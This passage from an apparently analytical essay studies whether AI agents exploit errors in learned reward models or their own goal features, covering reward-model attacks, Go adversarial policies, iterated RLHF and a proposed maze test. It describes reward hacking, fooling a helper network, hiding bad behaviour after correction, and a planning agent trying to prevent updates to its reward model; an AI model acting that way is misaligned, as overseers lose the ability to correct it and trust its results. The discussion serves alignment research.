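The weaknesses differed between models. Skywork gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to texts without punctuation.

Ordinary training more closely resembles an agent that simply raises its own learned reward, and it found far fewer of these responses. It often produced good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. This fits the formula from the drawer experiment, because a language model that starts out writing sensible answers rarely produces gibberish for training to reinforce. The dedicated attack also used information that an ordinary agent lacks, since the second reward model's scores indicated which responses were bad. Without the extra weight on those scores, the attack's success rate dropped to 16% in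 a test judged by another reward model. The training dynamics didn't rule out any responses, but finding the worst errors still took a search designed for that purpose.

Retraining gave some protection too. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the overrated responses to a reward model's training data as examples of bad answers, retrained it and repeated the attack. After two rounds the attack no longer worked, and language models could train on the new reward about three times as long before they began to exploit it. A language model could still write every response it could before, so the improvement came from correcting the reward model's errors. But the attack can't find responses that both reward models overrate, and they stopped once it failed. As in Go, a failed attack is weak evidence of safety, and a longer or different search might still find text that fools the retrained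 model.

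## From fooling an opponent to triggering one's own goal

In the robot games and in Go, an opponent worked against the victim. An agent that acts to raise a goal feature would have to cause the false activation in its own network itself. The cleaning robot, for example, has no opponent in the office who gains when its "floor is clean" feature is wrong. The game results therefore support premise 2 for such an agent only to the extent that its situation resembles the victim's in those games.

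### What changes without an opponent

An adversarial policy earns reward only when its victim fails, so it is trained to cause the victim's errors. The cleaning robot searches for a high reading on a feature, which it can also get from a clean floor. If vacuuming is the easiest way to get that reading, the robot will vacuum, which makes false activations harder to find than in the games. But the robot only needs a high reading, whereas an adversary must also turn its victim's error into a win. A search can also favour false cases without aiming at errors, as when the robots in *CRITICHACK* opened the wrong drawer more often. The lack of an opponent probably protects the robot least when the real goal is hard or impossible to achieve. If the floor has a coffee stain that the vacuum can't remove, only a false activation will give the highest reading.

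The robot also has different access to the network it must fool. The attackers could play against a frozen victim as often as they liked, and in Go they could also run its network on any position. The robot's goal feature is inside its own network, but a simple agent computes its features only from the picture in front of it. To compute them for an imagined room, it needs a world model that predicts its observations in enough detail. If a false activation depends on the exact edge of a shadow, a model that predicts only "dusty floor, lamp on" will miss it. The robot also can't reset the office after each failed attempt, and while it is still in training, its feature may change before it can exploit an error. These obstacles make self-deception harder for today's simpler agents. They would matter much less to an agent with fixed weights and a very accurate world model, which wouldn't have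 to learn about another agent's network by trial and error.

The largest gap in the inference is that most of the victims failed by acting badly. A disturbance almost anywhere in a runner's network can make it fall, but a false activation requires one particular quantity to rise. Hiding the opponent from the runners showed that seeing it made them fall, but not that any feature was falsely high. The best reply is that KataGo's value head and several learned rewards did give high scores to failures. However, people trained those outputs to score a whole situation, while a network forms a goal feature on its own.

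The victims' own moves also helped to defeat them. A robot alone with some furniture gets no such help, so it will find it harder to reach inputs that fool its network. But it also meets no resistance. KataGo would have saved the ring if it had detected the danger, whereas an agent that steers towards a high reading won't try to avoid one. The agent may also be able to stay in the fooling state once it gets there.

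### False activations in ordinary play

One agent has produced false activations without an opponent. *Understanding RL Vision* examined an agent trained for about 2 billion time steps on CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels in which a character jumps past enemies and saws to reach a coin. The agent has no memory and sees only the current picture. Its value function uses that picture to estimate the chance of reaching the coin, counting later success slightly less. The researchers looked for moments when this estimate was unusually far off and traced the estimate back to features that detect particular objects.

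At one point, the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, and the estimate rose from 95% to 98%. At another, it mistook the crouching agent for a saw, and the estimate fell from 94% to 85%. Each error lasted one time step and did not affect the agent's behaviour.

The false coin is small but direct evidence for premise 2, because the agent reached that state by ordinary play. It doesn't show that an agent would go back there. The coin may not even have been the agent's goal, since *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level run to the end even when the coin is elsewhere.

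The same work is also relevant to premise 1. The researchers started from random noise and adjusted the pixels to activate chosen neurons in the agent's network. For neurons beyond the first layer, this produced only featureless clouds of colour. They think the agent recognises objects by small patterns of pixels, which work within the game but behave unpredictably over the full range of possible images. This suggests that meaningless pictures can activate an agent's features, just as they can trigger an image classifier's labels. But the method returns a picture even if the neuron responds only faintly, so this is weaker evidence than the meaningless images that classifiers label with near certainty.

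Another experiment suggests that a goal may be harder to trigger falsely. The researchers edited the network's weights to make the agent blind to saws, and the share of levels it lost to saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%. When they left the network alone and made the saws invisible, the share rose to 32.20%, so the edited agent must have had other ways of detecting saws. If a goal depends on several detectors, a state has to fool enough of them at once, and finding a state that fools one would overstate the danger.

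### Training against a learned helper

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, Gleave and McLean (2023) apply the game results to the training of AI systems. Many plans for making a system safe rely on a *helper*, a second network, such as a reward model, that trains or checks the main one. Gleave and McLean argue that all current networks for non-trivial tasks are exploitable, and they knew of none that had withstood a well-resourced attack. When a helper provides the training signal, the main system is trained to raise the helper's output, which puts it in the position of an adversary. It doesn't have to be clever or hostile, because ordinary training can search for inputs that fool the helper. They worry mainly that the main system will learn the wrong aims as a result.

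They rate each plan's risk by how able the main system is to exploit its helper and how much incentive it has to do so. Ability corresponds roughly to premises 2 and 3, and incentive to premise 4. Training on a learned reward combines medium ability with high incentive, so they consider the risk high. Imitating demonstrations gives the system little incentive, so they consider the risk low to medium.

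The closest case to an agent with a goal feature is *imitative iterated distillation and amplification*, in which a model answers hard questions by putting other questions to copies of itself, and a new model learns to imitate the results. Gleave and McLean rate the model's ability to exploit itself as high, because it may have information about its own weaknesses, but its incentive as low, because it has reason to avoid questions that would make its copies fail. They rate the overall risk as medium. An agent may likewise be very good at finding its own errors and use that ability to avoid them.

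These ratings are subjective judgements. Gleave and McLean put the chance that somebody solves the general problem of robustness to such attacks at 20% before AI transforms society and 45% afterwards, with a 35% chance that nobody ever does. Their argument is strong for learned rewards, where experiments have since shown the predicted effect. It is weaker for a goal feature that forms inside the agent. If training rewards the true outcome, an agent that pursues false activations gets less reward, so training should correct the feature or reduce its influence. The danger is greater once training has stopped, or if the false activations only become reachable later.

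### Whether regular updates are enough

Critics of the argument point out that developers can keep collecting human judgements and retrain the reward model as the agent changes. In a discussion of the essay, one critic argued that the reward model therefore only has to be right about what the present agent does, not about every input, and that each update makes a little more training safe. On this view, poor robustness just means that people have to label more examples, and larger models have tended to need fewer.

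Gleave accepted that enough updates would probably produce an accurate reward model, but doubted that people could provide them fast enough. The number of labels needed might grow only in proportion to the difficulty of the task if the reward model generalises well from each correction, but it might grow exponentially if people have to correct most errors one by one. Gleave also thought that a mistake could have lasting effects, because once training has rewarded bad behaviour, a later correction might either remove it or teach the system to hide it better. The critic considered this kind of failure mostly harmless, because a system that exploits its reward model would just do less useful work, and developers would have a commercial reason to fix it.

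Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested regular reward model updates on small language models. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences between the current model's responses, trained a new reward model on them and then trained the language model against it. The preferences came from a much larger reward model in place of human judges. In the first round, the language model's true score eventually fell below zero as the model moved further from its starting point. When each round's training restarted from that point, the true score after four rounds stayed above zero even at large distances. The gap between the learned and true scores narrowed with each round, which supports the critic. But improvements slowed after three rounds, and some exploitation remained with every method they tested.

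Their most reliable method was to reset the language model to its original state before each round and train the reward model on all the preferences collected so far. When they continued from the latest language model, it often failed to recover from earlier exploitation, and its average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Gleave had suggested a similar reset in the discussion, returning the system to its last checkpoint after each correction and retraining it until people approved of the result. The failure to recover fits Gleave's concern about lasting effects, but Wolf and colleagues attribute it to the model's responses becoming less varied, not to hidden behaviour.

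The experiment doesn't settle the dispute. The researchers updated the reward model only once every 6,000 training steps, and more frequent updates might work better. The larger of the two reward model sizes they tested also did better, as the critic would expect. But the experiment was easier than real training in one way, because the simulated judge defined the true score and nothing could fool it, whereas a language model can fool people.

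For premise 2, updating shrinks the set of fooling states, but mainly around the states the agent has already visited. *reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* describes how a planning agent could get around these updates. It could find a false success in its world model and carry out the plan without having tried it before, so people would see the error only after the damage was done. If the agent foresees that an update would lower its score, it may also try to prevent the update. Resetting the network wouldn't undo what the agent had already done to its environment.

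The same post considers a penalty for any outcome unlike those seen before. Recognising that an outcome is new should be easier than judging whether it is good, so the penalty might keep the agent away from states where the reward model is unreliable. But the agent could look for states that fool the novelty detector too, and the penalty would discourage good new outcomes.

### Caring about the floor or about the reading

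The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that searching for overrated inputs is a fault of particular designs, not of intelligent agents in general. In these designs, a *planner* proposes plans, a *grader* scores them, and the system aims to find the plan with the highest score. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against a planner of comparable intelligence. But in his view nobody should build such a system anyway, because the planner works to defeat the grader.

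To explain the alternative, Turner imagines a mother who wants her child to work hard. He compares a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about plans that his mother would rate as hard work. At first, both behave well. The second child then notices that his mother likes the gym teacher and slightly overrates any plan that puts him near this teacher, so he starts to do that instead of studying. As he gets smarter, he finds larger errors in her judgement. The first child may also make mistakes about which plans involve hard work, but he has no reason to look for plans that produce them.

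Turner's criticism of these designs rests on the *optimiser's curse*: when an agent chooses the option that looks best, it tends to choose one whose value it has overestimated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cleaning robot compares plans that would all clean the same area, and that its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 m². If it picks the best-looking of 10 plans, it will overestimate the result by 3.1 m² on average. With 1,000 plans the average overestimate is 6.5 m², and with a million it is 9.7 m². The overestimate can grow much faster if a few plans produce enormous errors, as fooling inputs do in many networks. An agent that considers only a few sensible plans therefore faces much smaller errors than one that searches every possible plan.

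Turner's argument challenges premise 4, because a goal feature might influence a robot's decisions without the robot ever aiming for a high reading. For example, the cheese channels in the maze agent may only carry the cheese's location to the rest of the network. The argument doesn't affect premise 2, since the same fooling states are reachable whatever the agent cares about. Turner does accept that an agent would find false diamonds if it searched all plans for the one that most strongly activates its own concept of a diamond.

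The objection also applies more to an agent's own planning than to its training. Turner distinguishes an agent that aims at high scores from one whose training merely used scores to shape its behaviour. A robot can learn to open the wrong drawer because training rewarded it for that, even if it has never represented the reward model and has no wish to fool it. In that case, the training procedure does the steering that premise 4 describes.

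### When the goal counts the false case as genuine

Suppose a planning robot considers laying a photograph of bare floorboards over some dirt. This plan scores well if the robot judges plans by the reading it expects to get afterward, but badly if it applies its present goal to the state it predicts, which includes the dirt under the photograph. Judging plans by the predicted state therefore protects the robot from deliberately deceiving itself.

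But it doesn't protect a robot whose goal is itself mistaken. The robot may have learned a notion of "clean" that includes a certain mixture of dust and floor polish. It could predict that state perfectly, with no deception in its plan, and still judge it to be clean. One reply to Turner uses an imaginary object that is easier to make than a diamond but also fits the agent's concept of a diamond. An agent that wants as many diamonds as possible would make these objects and have no reason to regard them as fakes. Premise 4 would then hold even if the agent had no desire to be fooled.

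A defender of Turner's view answered that the agent still has no reason to think of the cheap objects. It earned its rewards in training by finding real diamonds, so it has learned methods that lead to diamonds, such as studying geology or visiting jewellers. The defender compared this to taking 10,000 pictures from an image generator and choosing the ones that a face classifier scores highest. He or she expected those pictures still to show faces, because the generator mostly makes natural images, whereas a free search over pixels would find nonsense. This was a prediction, not an experimental result, but it fits the attacks on reward models for text, where ordinary training exposed far fewer errors than a dedicated search.

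The critic replied that a good planner combines what it knows in new ways. An agent that can think of opening a printing shop to make money can also think of printing the money. Training may also pass errors in the value estimate on to the policy. If the estimate overrates blue diamonds, the policy learns to favour whatever leads to them, and an agent that later finds blue paint may use it on its diamonds. The agent's existing habits wouldn't lead it to the paint, but a planner that tries to raise the estimate could find it.

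Both sides may be right about different agents. An agent that mostly repeats what worked in training stays away from many fooling states its environment would allow. As it searches more widely, it relies less on those habits and more on the accuracy of its goal. An agent that cares about the real property and knows its judgement can fail should be suspicious of plans that score far better than anything it has seen. This suspicion gives it some protection, but only against errors it can recognise as possible errors.

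### A direct test

A direct test would need a known goal feature, a separate measurement of the property it tracks, and a policy that can influence the feature only by acting. The game, driving and robot experiments each lack at least one of these. A maze game with movable blocks and lamps could provide all three. The simulator would record whether cheese was really present, and the agent would see only a picture.

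Researchers would first have to show that the feature matters to the agent's choices. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) describes suitable checks. One measures how well a simple classifier can read a property from the network's activations, using the score

(accuracy − accuracy of always guessing the commonest answer) / (1 − accuracy of always guessing the commonest answer)

If always guessing "no cheese" is right 60% of the time and the classifier is right 90% of the time, the score is 0.75. A high score shows only that the activations contain the information. The researchers therefore also edit the activations in the direction the classifier found and check whether the agent's action changes as predicted. They compare the result with that of an equally large edit in a random direction. Testing the classifier on random play would show whether it still works in states the agent rarely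 visits, where fooling states are more likely.

An agent may not have a single quantity that rises when it sees its goal. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* extended the work on the maze agent to an agent that collects several kinds of object. Strongly negative activations marked the regions of interest and became much more positive as the agent collected the objects. Researchers would have to establish which direction counts as "up", and whether the agent acts to raise the feature or only uses it to locate things.

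They could then freeze a copy of the network and edit pixels to look for pictures that make the feature high with no cheese present, which would test premise 1. To test premise 2 with the strongest available search, they would next train a separate policy, with the agent's usual controls, to raise the feature in the frozen copy, and reward it only when the simulator confirmed that there was no cheese. As with the driving attacks, they could measure how much protection the dynamics provide by the share of the editing effect that acting can achieve. For example, if the feature normally reads 1 without cheese, and editing raises it to 9 but acting only to 3, the share is (3 − 1) / (9 − 1), or 25%.

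The test should begin in a small environment, because in a large one a failed search might only mean that the search was too weak. An open room of 15 by 15 squares with the agent and two identical blocks has about 5.6 million arrangements. A computer could work out which of these the agent can reach and run the network on each reachable one. If none of them activated the feature, the researchers would know that the dynamics exclude false activations in that room. They could then add a lamp or a third block and see when false activations become reachable.

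To test premise 3, they would train another policy on the feature's reading alone, without telling it whether cheese was present. Comparing it with the dedicated attacker would show how much the attacker gained from being rewarded specifically for errors. They could also hold the feature at its ordinary value in a fooling state. If the agent then stopped treating the state as if it contained cheese, the false activation must have caused its behaviour.

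Testing premise 4 requires an agent that can remember and plan. The researchers could let it build a false cheese out of blocks and give it an easy way to check whether the object was real. An agent that cares about cheese should be willing to spend a little effort checking, and should leave if it finds none. An agent that cares only about the reading has no reason to check, and would avoid checking if the result might lower the reading. If an agent checks, learns exactly what the object is made of and still treats it as cheese, its goal probably includes false cheese.
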